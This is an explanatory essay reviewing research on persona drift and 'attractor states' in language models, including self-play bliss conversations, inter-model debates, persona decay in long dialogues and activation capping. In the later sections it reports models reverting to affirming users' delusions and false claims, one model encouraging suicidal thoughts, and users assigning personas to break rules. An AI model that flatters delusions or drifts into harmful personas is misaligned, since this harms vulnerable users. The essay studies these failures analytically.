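When a series is short, regressing each step on the position before it tends to give a negative slope, even if the process has no equilibrium. A random walk adds an independent step at each turn, so its true slope is zero. Suppose a walk starts at 0 and moves up one for heads and down one for tails, for three tosses. Of the eight equally likely walks, two give a slope of 0, four give −1 and two give −2, so the average is −1. This bias arises because the regression compares each position with the average of the same few positions, and the highest point of a walk can only be followed by a fall.

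The bias shrinks slowly as the series gets longer. *Jackknife Bias Reduction in the Presence of a Unit Root* (Chambers and Kyriacou, 2010) simulated 100,000 random walks at each of several lengths and found an average slope of −0.20 with 24 steps and −0.03 with 192. For a series of eight points, a standard approximation quoted in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) gives about −0.5, although the paper warns that the approximation is inaccurate for short series. The paper's own correction is available only for ten points or more. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) compared several ways of estimating carryover and found that all of them performed poorly with ten points.

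The slopes near −1 therefore fit independent noise somewhat better than a random walk, but seven changes are too few to rule out a random walk or a slow trend. The direct observations, which are more useful, show that the distances stayed within a limited range over the turns tested, even as the requests in the rewriting task became more insistent, and that reminders often helped. This is evidence against rapid runaway drift in these 2024 models, but it does not establish a long-run level.

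Evidence from longer conversations is mixed. *AMEL* (2026) asked models to judge an item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had gone the same way. The resulting bias did not grow with the number of earlier judgments, which *AMEL* interprets as consistent with the equilibrium account. But the experiment fixed the proportion of each verdict in advance, so it doesn't show whether a model's own drift would build up. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues in which several model architectures followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. That decline could still level off later.

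*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses a better regression for detecting such trends. It measures the distance between a model's judge scores with and without an assigned persona, and regresses that distance on the turn number over 100 turns. The turn number has no measurement noise, so there is no mathematical coupling. Using the model's own default as the reference also keeps differences between models out of the distance. A single random walk can still look like a trend, so this design needs many conversations.

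### Switching behind a stable average

Like an average score, an average distance that stayed level would not show whether conversations drift slightly, keep switching personas or lock into one. Suppose replies from the Assistant persona are always at distance 10 from the reference and replies from another persona are always at distance 30. If a quarter of conversations are in the other persona at every turn, the average distance is always 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15, although no reply is at distance 15. Every conversation could be switching, with a 2% chance per turn of leaving the Assistant persona and a 6% chance of returning, or a quarter of conversations could be locked into the other persona.

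In a very long conversation that switches between distances 10 and 30, the regression would find a real pull toward 15. At distance 10, there is a 2% chance of moving up by 20, so the expected change is +0.4. At distance 30, there is a 6% chance of moving down by 20, so the expected change is −1.2. The line through these two points has a slope of −0.08 and crosses zero at 15. The recurrence would correctly predict the average distance but describe a steady, moderate drift that never occurs. This difference matters in practice because an operator might accept replies that are always slightly off but be unwilling to run an agent that spends a quarter of its time in a different persona.

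Eight turns are too few to tell these cases apart, since about 81% of the switching conversations would contain no switch. In 800 turns, a switching conversation would leave the Assistant persona about 12 times. Its average distance would usually be fairly close to 15, whereas under lock-in each conversation's average would stay at 10 or 30. Under a random walk, the spread between conversations that started at the same distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so it would be ten times as wide at turn 800 as at turn 8.

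The regression would also become useful at that length. About 2.5% of long random walks with *n* steps give a slope below −16.9/*n* (Mikusheva, 2007, lecture notes, *Unit Roots*). That threshold is −0.085 for 200 steps, so an estimated slope of −0.08 could come from a random walk. For 800 steps the threshold is −0.021, and the same slope would be clear evidence of a pull, whether from gradual correction or from switching.

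## Models left to talk to each other

In *self-play*, two copies of a model talk to each other, and the model writes every message after the opening. With no user involved, the probability of each reply depends only on the transcript so far, as in the theorem about a model that runs on its own output. Self-play is therefore the closest practical experiment to the long-run limit.

Self-play is also an unusual situation for a model. A user brings up new subjects, objects to strange replies and leaves once the question is answered. A task supplies error messages and test results that the model did not write. Two copies talking without a task have none of these outside influences, and each receives the other's messages where a user's would normally appear. A deployed model may therefore behave quite differently from the same model in self-play.

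### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks, followed by spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. The 90–100% figure refers to the talk of consciousness, though it is sometimes mistaken for the frequency of the spiritual phase, which Anthropic gives only as "most".

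Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%. Some of the counts varied widely between conversations. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total.

The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, where about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one of them, the model began by planning a criminal network for a tester who was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and ended with short lines of Buddhist terms. The chance of entering the state is probably not the same at every turn, because the earlier phases take time, but if it were, it would be about 0.28% per turn, and half of such conversations would reach the state by turn 250.

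When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They typically still discussed consciousness and thanked each other but stopped before the spiritual phase, so the absorbing state was the end of the conversation rather than bliss. Part of the bliss phase may occur because the software requires more messages after the models have finished their conversation.

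Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a different explanation, in which a slight bias towards such topics grows because the model keeps building on its own output. This growth can level off. For example, if each reply keeps 90% of the previous reply's warmth and adds 0.1 of its own, warmth rises from 0.1 towards a limit of 1, ten times the bias in a single reply.

The bias can grow in self-play because each copy reads its partner's replies as a user's, so the martingale argument that each persona's average weight stays constant does not hold. Few users are as enthusiastic as Claude, so each copy may treat its partner's ordinary warmth as strong evidence of an exceptionally warm conversation.

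Other models settle on different topics. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations in which two copies of GPT-5.2 turned to engineering, and in one example kept revising a template for a "Growth Contract". Even successive Claude models differ. According to the notes in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of 200 conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, in about 50%. Consciousness was also the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, but in only about 35% of conversations. This is compatible with the earlier 90–100% if the copies nearly always raised the subject but often spent more of the conversation on something else. A long-run share of "consciousness" would therefore depend on whether the label means that the subject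 came up or that it was the main topic.

### What "attractor" means

Anthropic calls the bliss phase an "attractor state", and most later studies use the same word. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a state or set of states that a process approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead to it form its *basin*. Writers on language models often use the word more loosely. *mapping llm attractor states*, for example, uses it for stable patterns that resist disturbance "up to a point".

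A model can eventually leave such a pattern if the software can sample any token. The closest equivalent in a Markov chain is a state that rollouts enter easily and leave rarely. An absorbing state is different because rollouts may hardly ever enter it. To show that the pattern is an attractor, researchers would have to show that rollouts reach it from different starting points and return after being pushed away from it. Similar endings after 20 or 30 turns are partial evidence that rollouts reach it from different starting points, but no evidence that they would return.

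### Debates between copies and between models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. Two copies of a model debated for 20 turns, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Claude Opus 4.5 ran for only 10 turns, to save money. A program called SBERT turned each reply into 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average of all replies on the same topic from each reply's numbers. Without this step, two models might look alike merely because both were discussing zoos.

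Ko and Geiping measured how distinct each model's final replies were. A model's *spread* is the average squared distance of its final replies from their centre. Its *separation score* is the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by its spread. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions.

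But the score cannot fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so

score = 1 + (neighbour's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread.

Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score 2. The spread of GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash's nearest neighbour, is twice that of Gemini Flash, so Gemini Flash would score 3 even if their centres coincided.

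A silhouette score is better evidence. It compares each final reply's distance from others in its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the replies by model gave 0.07, which is low but higher than random groupings would give. The models' final replies do seem to differ, though less distinctly than the separation scores suggest. Grouping by topic gave −0.03, which is not very informative because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences between topics.

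Two controls support the finding that where a debate ends depends on the model. Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral discussants, and the models still moved to different regions. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable places. However, the repeats began from the same openings, so they don't test whether different openings lead to the same ending.

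An attractor should also pull conversations on different topics closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five. This is only weak evidence against a common endpoint, because six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, so that value probably describes the similarly worded opening messages they shared rather than their replies. It would be more useful to know whether the replies had stopped changing by turn 20. Across all the debates, a judge's rating of agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, so the conversations had changed a great deal before they were cut off.

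Ko and Geiping then had different models debate each other. They compared the distance between the two models' final replies with the distance between the same models' final replies in self-play. Across 17 pairs, the replies were on average 23.6% closer in the joint debates, with results ranging from 1.3% farther apart to 68% closer. Some of this difference may not come from the models influencing each other's style, because two models in one debate discuss the same points, while two separate self-play debates may have moved on to different ones.

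They also measured which model moved more, using a score called *pull*, which is 0 if a model ends where it did in self-play and 1 if it ends where its partner did in self-play. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67, although nano faced only one partner. However, 0 is the wrong baseline because the model's own self-play reply appears on both sides of the calculation, which produces the same mathematical coupling as in the regressions on distance. If both models' final replies were random points around one shared centre and neither model influenced the other, the average pull would be 0.5.

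Haiku's resistance is harder to explain away, because its final replies in self-play were about as spread out as Grok 4.1's, yet Grok's average pull was 0.52. Haiku also commented on the conversation itself far more often than the other models, and its partners did so more often than they had in self-play. If one model can influence another like this, the long-run shares depend on both models, or on the model and its user, rather than on one model alone.

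### Dialogues that reach the last phase and stay

The longest dialogues labeled at every stage are in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026). In each dialogue, two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that gave them complete freedom. Seven models held at least five dialogues each. A judge read a moving window of 14 messages and assigned it one of six phases, from initialization to "symbolic compression". Lopez-Sola and colleagues count the last two phases as the bliss state.

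Four of the models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5) reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. If all 20 of their main dialogues did so, they spent at least 600 messages in total in bliss without a lasting return, though the judge's window would hide a return of a few messages. The 95% upper bound on the chance of returning is then 3/600, or 0.5% per message. The data are therefore consistent with an absorbing state, which the models would never leave, but also with one that lasts 200 messages on average.

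The difference affects the long-run share less than it might seem to. If the models take at most 30 messages on average to enter the bliss state, their chance of entering it is at least 3.3% per message. With a 0.5% chance per message of leaving, they would still spend about 87% of the time in it. This assumes that a dialogue that left the state would re-enter it as easily as a fresh one enters it.

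That assumption may be wrong, because the opening message affects the outcome. With DeepSeek, the researchers ran three dialogues under the same prompt but opened them with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!" None reached bliss, while all five ordinary dialogues did. If the opening made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance one time in 56. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that models reach bliss from different starting points, but the main dialogues all began with the same greeting. The arithmetic dialogues might have reached bliss later or settled into a different pattern.

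The researchers also plotted how fast the phase was changing against the phase, to show that the bliss dialogues settle. The rate approached zero in the last phases, as it would at a stable point. But the scale ends at phase 6, so a dialogue that reaches it can only stay or fall back. The plot therefore adds little to the observation that the dialogues stayed there.

Most dialogues in the other three models, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed in earlier phases, and the paper describes them as cycling without settling. This may be because the scale's phases describe only one route to bliss. In a published example, two copies of Grok discuss a fictional flood lawsuit and repeatedly propose to "stay inside the flood docket" and watch the next appeal or hearing. The judge labelled this dialogue phase 1, although it looks at least as stuck as those that reached bliss.

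Some dialogues end in verbatim repetition. Two copies of Gemini, for example, ended by sending each other the word "Presence" in brackets. Once the context contains enough identical messages, another copy is by far the most likely continuation, as in the earlier example of a model that repeats one word. Because a dialogue winding down into farewells can look like phase 6, the last phase, Lopez-Sola and colleagues confirmed that phase only if the dialogue had spent several windows in phase 4 or above before the repetition began. This rule excludes plain goodbyes but may not exclude grateful ones, because phase 4 is the expression of gratitude, which Claude Opus 4 also produced in the conversations it chose to end.

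It is also unclear whether bliss is a different persona. The researchers placed finished dialogues in the models' context and then sent requests for dangerous scientific information. Most of the models that had often complied without a dialogue gave safe answers more often with one. On DeepSeek, an arithmetic dialogue had a similar effect, so the spiritual content may not be the cause. The style had changed completely, but the Assistant's caution was intact or stronger. By contrast, Claude Haiku's dialogues mostly stayed out of bliss, but with one in its context, the model declined all 42 questions of a survey on worldviews, though it had answered them all without the dialogue. A judge who labels only the style of a conversation would miss that change in behavior.

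### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

A process can also settle into a cycle rather than a single state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions. Wang and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the average share of characters that must change to turn one version into the version two rounds later, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B 0.60.

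The cycle occurs because the model sees only the latest version and must write something different with the same meaning. The version before it meets both requirements, and the model has already given it a high probability once. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

The cycles persisted even when the experiment alternated between four models or four prompts. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. But the procedure favoured repetition, because at each round the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. This is close to greedy sampling, which must end in a cycle. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern.

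In the two-state chain, a perfect cycle means that *a* and *b* are both 1. Each state takes up half of the turns in the long run, but the probability of being in a given state alternates between 0 and 100% and never converges, so a fixed cutoff is misleading. If a process has a 95% chance of switching at every turn, an observer who looks only at every second turn finds it in the same state 90.5% of the time and would think it very stable. Studies of dialogue can make this mistake when they label only one of the two speakers.

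### Longer runs and deliberate disturbances

For the bliss dialogues, an absorbing state and slow mixing both remain possible. Ko and Geiping's debates are weaker evidence for either, since their replies may still have been changing at turn 20. Longer runs would help distinguish these two possibilities from each other and from a third, that the endings were only similar at the cutoff. If none of the 20 bliss dialogues returned in 600 messages each, the upper bound on the chance of returning would fall from 0.5% to about 0.03% per message, which implies an average stay of at least 3,800 messages. Under slow mixing, some dialogues would leave bliss and others would enter it late, including some that began with arithmetic, until the opening no longer mattered. If the endings were only similar at the cutoff, the dialogues would pass through bliss into something else.

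Running a loop for more steps has already changed one result. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, inserted foreign text partway through, and sorted the results into clusters of similar texts. With an insertion of 1,500 tokens, 51% of the loops that kept their full history were still in the cluster they had been pushed into, but with 2,000 tokens only 32% were. It looked as if loops were more likely to stay in some clusters than in others. After another 50 steps, the gap between the two insertion lengths had shrunk by 73% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

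In Kaplanski's undisturbed runs, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. With an insertion of about 40 tokens, half of the runs ended differently from their undisturbed counterparts, which is only about 15 percentage points above that baseline. Even a 400-token insertion added only about 32 points.

Whether an insertion had a lasting effect depended on how much of its history the loop kept in context. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs ended outside their original cluster after a 400-token insertion. With the full history, about 50% did, rising to 75–80% for a 1,500-token insertion. So a loop that returns after a disturbance may have been pulled back by an attractor, or the foreign text may just have dropped out of its context. In a third design, each output replaced the whole context. An insertion that replaced an output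 nearly always changed the ending, because the context then contained nothing else. When the model received the same text for one step and the software then discarded it, only 12–32% of runs ended differently.

The same method could test whether the bliss state is an attractor. Researchers would copy a dialogue that has been in the state for 20 messages, insert a programming question into one copy, and let both continue. They would need many pairs, because even undisturbed copies diverge, and they would have to repeat the test with the question deleted after a few turns. A return to bliss while the question is still in context would be much better evidence of an attractor than a return after it has been deleted.

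## Experiments on personas in long dialogues

Self-play shows which persona a model drifts toward when it isn't assigned one. Operators usually assign a persona, and most experiments on assigned personas measure how much of the persona remains after a certain number of turns. Few follow individual conversations closely enough to see whether a lost persona returns.

### Eight rounds between two prompted copies

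In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) let two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be full of joy. Each of the 100 prompts came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely the text was to be French. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers returned to that point in the transcript, replaced the partner's message with the probe and let the copy answer again. They kept the probe and its answer out of the conversation.

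Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B increasingly followed its partner's prompt instead of its own. As before, an average score could reflect either switching or gradual drift. If the prompt asked for French, a score of 0.6 would probably mean that about 60% of the replies were still in French, but if it asked for joy, the same score could mean that every reply was a little less joyful.

The hypothesis mentioned at the start, that the growing conversation outweighs the system prompt, comes from Li and colleagues. A language model contains many *attention heads*, units that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A head gives every token *i* in the context a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

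weight of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all tokens in the context. The prompt's share of attention, *S*, is the total weight of its tokens. If the prompt has *m* tokens, the context has *t*, and each prompt token gets *c* times the weight of any other token, then

*S* = *cm* / (*cm* + *t* − *m*).

With equal weights (*c* = 1), this is the prompt's share of the text. With *c* = 9, a 100-token prompt gets 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 8% in one of 10,000. A higher weight delays the decline, but the weight would have to keep growing with the context to stop it.

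The share that Li and colleagues measured fell less smoothly. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, it stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a geometric argument about a simplified model, which represents each token as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The argument assumes that the arrows for the system prompt all lie in a narrow cone and that the model's internal transformations keep them there. Attention adds up the transformed arrows with positive weights, which also gives an arrow inside the cone, so the model's own text stays close to the prompt. A user's words can lie outside the cone. When they do, they widen the cone that contains the whole conversation, and the prompt's cone becomes a smaller part of it.

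The argument explains the pattern only loosely. It concerns where the vectors lie, and the step from a wider cone to a smaller share of attention rests on intuition. One of its results is that random user tokens almost certainly fill the whole space once there are about four times as many tokens as dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context length.

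Attention decay would affect the long-run mixture. If the chance of leaving a persona rises as the prompt's share falls, a rate estimated from the first eight rounds is too low for later ones. But if the software always keeps the system prompt, the prompt's share stops falling once the context reaches its maximum length (at 0.9% for *c* = 9 and 100,000 tokens), and the rates could then stabilize. Compaction would raise the share again each time it shortens the context.

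To test the idea, Li and colleagues increased the model's attention to the prompt. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the share *S* with *S*^*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. With split-softmax, LLaMA2 followed its prompts better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages worked less well than split-softmax early in the conversation and better later. These results show that attention to the prompt affects compliance, but extra attention might help even if something else caused the drift.

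### A hundred rounds with fixed questions

As a self-chat gets longer, it also contains more text in the partner's character, so either could cause drift. Li and colleagues ran another version in which the partner had no system prompt. They think this rules out the partner's instruction as the cause, but the partner still wrote half of the text.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, replaced the conversation partner with prepared questions. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran dialogues of over 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews that asked the character about topics such as childhood or favourite books. Others, which they call goal-oriented, consisted of requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four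 days in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked separate test questions at each point.

A judge's ratings of the character's knowledge, style and consistency fell in both kinds of dialogue, but further in the goal-oriented ones. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. The longest dialogues stayed well within the models' context limits, so the description of the character never dropped out of the context. Larger models lost less of their persona, but even the largest lost some.

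The characters' personality scores and vocabulary moved towards those of the same model without an assigned persona, not towards those of random other characters. At the start, Gemini playing the boastful Gaston used words such as "Magnificent", while Gemini without a persona mentioned being an AI. By the end of the dialogues, a program that searches for such distinguishing patterns found 41% fewer of them across all models and characters.

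It is unclear how far this decline continues. If the number of patterns fell by the same fraction in every round, a 41% drop in about 100 rounds would mean a half-life of about 130 rounds. A tenth of the patterns would be left after about 430 rounds, and the default persona would eventually replace the character completely. But the same figure would also fit a decline that stopped at 59% of the original number after the first 50 rounds, in which case a weakened version of the character would remain indefinitely.

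The return to the default was partly an improvement for safety. Early in an interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. The characters also became more likely to refuse harmless requests during the interviews. If an operator assigned a model the role of a Socratic tutor, a similar drift might lead it to gradually start giving pupils the answers.

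### Position along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measures the same kind of movement in the model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a jester, an oracle and a hive, using five system prompts per role and 240 questions. A judge discarded the replies that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity over the remaining replies to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role. The axis runs from the average vector for the roles the model played fully to the average for its default replies.

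In all three models, this direction is close to the one along which the roles differ most. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards towards the other. To follow a conversation, the researchers average the activity over each reply's tokens and calculate how far along the axis the average lies, which gives one number per turn.

Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in the Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings reliably moved them away from it. When the researchers directly pushed a model's activations far away from that persona, it often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style that resembles the bliss conversations between copies of Claude.

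Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas move towards the Assistant, whereas these models moved away from it. The two findings are compatible if drift depends largely on the subject of the conversation. Recipes and travel plans are the kind of bounded task that kept models in the Assistant persona here, so they would also move a model playing a vampire towards it. A single long-run share for a model would then be of little use without a description of what its users talk about. It would also be useful to know whether a model that has drifted with a distressed user returns to the Assistant persona when the conversation turns to code. If it does, it could be responding to the new subject, with little lasting influence from the earlier drift.

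The axis can't show every change of persona. In Llama 3.3 70B, a hermit and a ghost both lie near the far end, so a model that switched from one to the other might barely move along it. The researchers needed between 4 and 19 directions to capture 70% of the variation between roles.

They also used the axis to limit drift, with a method called *activation capping*. Let *h* be the model's activity at some point, *u* the axis scaled to length 1, and *x* the position of *h* along it. If *x* falls below a limit *L*, the software replaces *h* with

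*h* + (*L* − *x*)*u*.

This puts the position back at *L* and leaves every other direction unchanged. For example, if the limit is 5 and the position is 2, the software adds 3 units of *u*. Capping changes nothing while the position stays above the limit, which may be why it did not reduce the models' abilities. It reduced harmful or bizarre replies, both in conversations that cause drift and when users tried to get the model to break its rules by assigning it a persona. It also mitigated the harmful replies in the conversation where Llama came to encourage suicidal thoughts.

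Capping prevents one kind of departure from the Assistant persona without making the persona more stable in other respects. The distressed messages are still in the context, so the model might drift as soon as the software removed the cap. While the cap is on, the software holds the position along the axis above the limit, so that position is no longer a fair measure of drift and researchers would have to judge the text instead.

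### What models say about themselves and what they do

Asking a model about its persona can miss drift, because its answers can stay the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with strong, moderate or weak ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself, and three judge models rated it on the corresponding form for observers. Both forms are scored from 0 to 36.

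Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-report hardly changed, rising by 0.2 points for strong symptoms and staying the same for moderate ones. The observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for strong symptoms and 2.4 for moderate ones. For strong symptoms, the observers' ratings fell most for GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6.

The real decline was probably larger, because the observers each time rated all the turns so far. If their ratings behave like averages over turns, a fall of 3.5 points means the last twelve turns scored on average 5.25 points lower than the first six.

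The steady self-reports are also relevant to attention decay. The symptom questionnaire covers exactly what the system prompt describes, so a model can answer it from the prompt. The answers were still right at turn 18, which suggests that the description remained available to the model, even though the model increasingly failed to apply it without being asked. Attention decay could still explain this if the remaining attention to the prompt were enough for a direct question but not for an ordinary reply.

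Models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly even without a long conversation. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave the models no persona, the models' average self-report was 14.7, while observers who read their account of a workday rated them 2.2. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave in everyday tasks, for instance when a user's requirements can't all be met. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores differed from measured behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Measured behaviour also varied by register, the style of language used in a particular situation, with a model's scores on a trait typically spanning 23.4 points across four registers. A conversation that moves from a formal register to a casual one could therefore look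 like persona drift when the model is only behaving as it always does in that register.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by several of the same researchers, found a much steeper decline. It used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had judges rate each block of four turns separately. The persona was a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. On a scale from 0 to 54, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four of 28. It fell by about 8 points between the first and second blocks, then by about 2.4 points per block, and was still falling at the end. At that rate it would reach zero about 13 turns later, so it has to level off soon, but we don't know whether it does so at the level of a model without a persona.

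This score may exaggerate the change in persona. The judges saw only four turns at a time and counted the symptoms visible in them. A real student who had already told a friend about lost homework and wandering attention wouldn't mention them again every few minutes. Ratings of conversations with real students would show how much of the decline comes from having already described the symptoms.

### Personas in trading decisions

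A persona can also show in an agent's actions. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models trade Apple or Tesla shares over 102 days of historical prices and news. Each day the model chose to buy, hold or sell while playing an investor who was overconfident, loss-averse or inclined to follow the herd.

Each day's prompt contained the persona, the day's market information, the previous action, its return and the running total, but not the full history of earlier decisions. This design removes most of the usual reasons for drift. No growing transcript separates the persona description from the current decision, and the model influences its own later behavior almost entirely through its last action and its results. Apart from the changing market, the process is close to a Markov chain by construction.

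The personas changed how the models traded, compared with no persona, but often failed to produce a coherent investor. Some led to nearly the same action every day. Others produced varied actions, but switched between them so irregularly that repeated runs of the same persona had little in common.

A simple measure of consistency would have given a high score to the first kind of failure. The researchers compared how often actions differed between two runs with different personas and between two runs with the same persona. If the overconfident investor always bought and the loss-averse one always held, runs with different personas would differ every day and runs with the same persona never would. This would be a perfect result, even though a loss-averse investor should respond to losses and this one would ignore them. The researchers therefore also measured the variety of actions by their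 *entropy*, which is 0 if a run contains only one action and 1.10 if it contains all three equally often, and checked whether each persona reacted as its description implies.

The same problem affects long-run shares. An agent that holds on 90% of days in every run has a very stable mixture of actions, but this stability is weak evidence that a persona is guiding them. Giving the models an example, asking them to reason first, and training one of them further did not consistently solve either problem. There was no long context here, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation for incoherent personas.

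### After a reminder or a correction

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also tested how well reminders restore the persona of the student with ADHD. The software deleted each reminder after one reply. Repeating the full description slowed the decline after turn 8 by 35–38%, and telling the model in two sentences to remember its persona slowed it by 22–27%. In a third version, a monitor model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction for the current situation, such as telling the student to show more restlessness. This slowed the decline by 87%.

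Placing the full description just before a reply worked less well than the tailored instruction. The two should have worked about equally well if the model had only lost track of its prompt, so this again suggests that models have difficulty applying the description. But the monitor wrote its instructions from the same list of symptoms that the judges used, so part of their advantage may come from targeting what the judges checked for.

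Reminders had only a brief effect. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 if none did. The average fall of 5.2 includes the steep fall at the start. If that first fall was about 8 points, as it was without reminders, the later ones still averaged almost 4. The replies the model wrote under a reminder stayed in the transcript, so a few in-character replies were evidently not enough to maintain the persona.

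A correction can also wear off in this way after a model has drifted into agreeing with a delusional user. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested models from the Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen families with simulated users. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or had it assess its own conduct midway through the conversation. Each method led the model to disagree openly with the user, but it went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of conversation. The study is small and tested most of the interventions on only one model.

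When Luthra presented the same claims on their own, the model criticised them correctly, so it had the necessary knowledge. Luthra favours the untested explanation that the model continues the pattern of its earlier affirmations. In the Bayesian account from earlier, ten affirming replies that each double the odds of an affirming character raise them from even to 1,024 to 1. A critical reply that is 100 times as likely from a critical character still leaves them at about 10 to 1, so the next reply will probably affirm the delusion again.

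But the user's earlier messages are also in the context, and they could have the same effect without the model's replies. Presenting a claim on its own removes both, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The experiment does show that the model returned to the drifted state after a disturbance, which is part of what defines an attractor, but it did so only while the user kept pushing it there.

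*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user repeated the same false statement, for example that a square has five sides. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, even though the user's claim stayed the same. This looks more like a chain in which the model can return to an earlier state than like lock-in or a steady decline, at least for a false statement that is easy to recognise.

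### Separating the causes

The effect of conversation length is hard to isolate because longer conversations also contain more of the other things that could affect a model's behavior. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from people who had experienced psychological harm, and longer histories substantially increased harmful responses. But longer histories of this kind also contain more delusional messages from the user and more agreement from a chatbot. 404 Media reports a study in which the safer models became more cautious as a delusional conversation went on, so longer conversations do not make every model more harmful.

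In the dialogues by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the persona faded more slowly during interviews than during ordinary requests, but it still faded. In the interviews, the context contains questions addressed to the character and the model's own in-character replies. These may slow the decline, but they don't prevent it. The experiment can't separate their effects, because the interviews differ from the requests in both respects.

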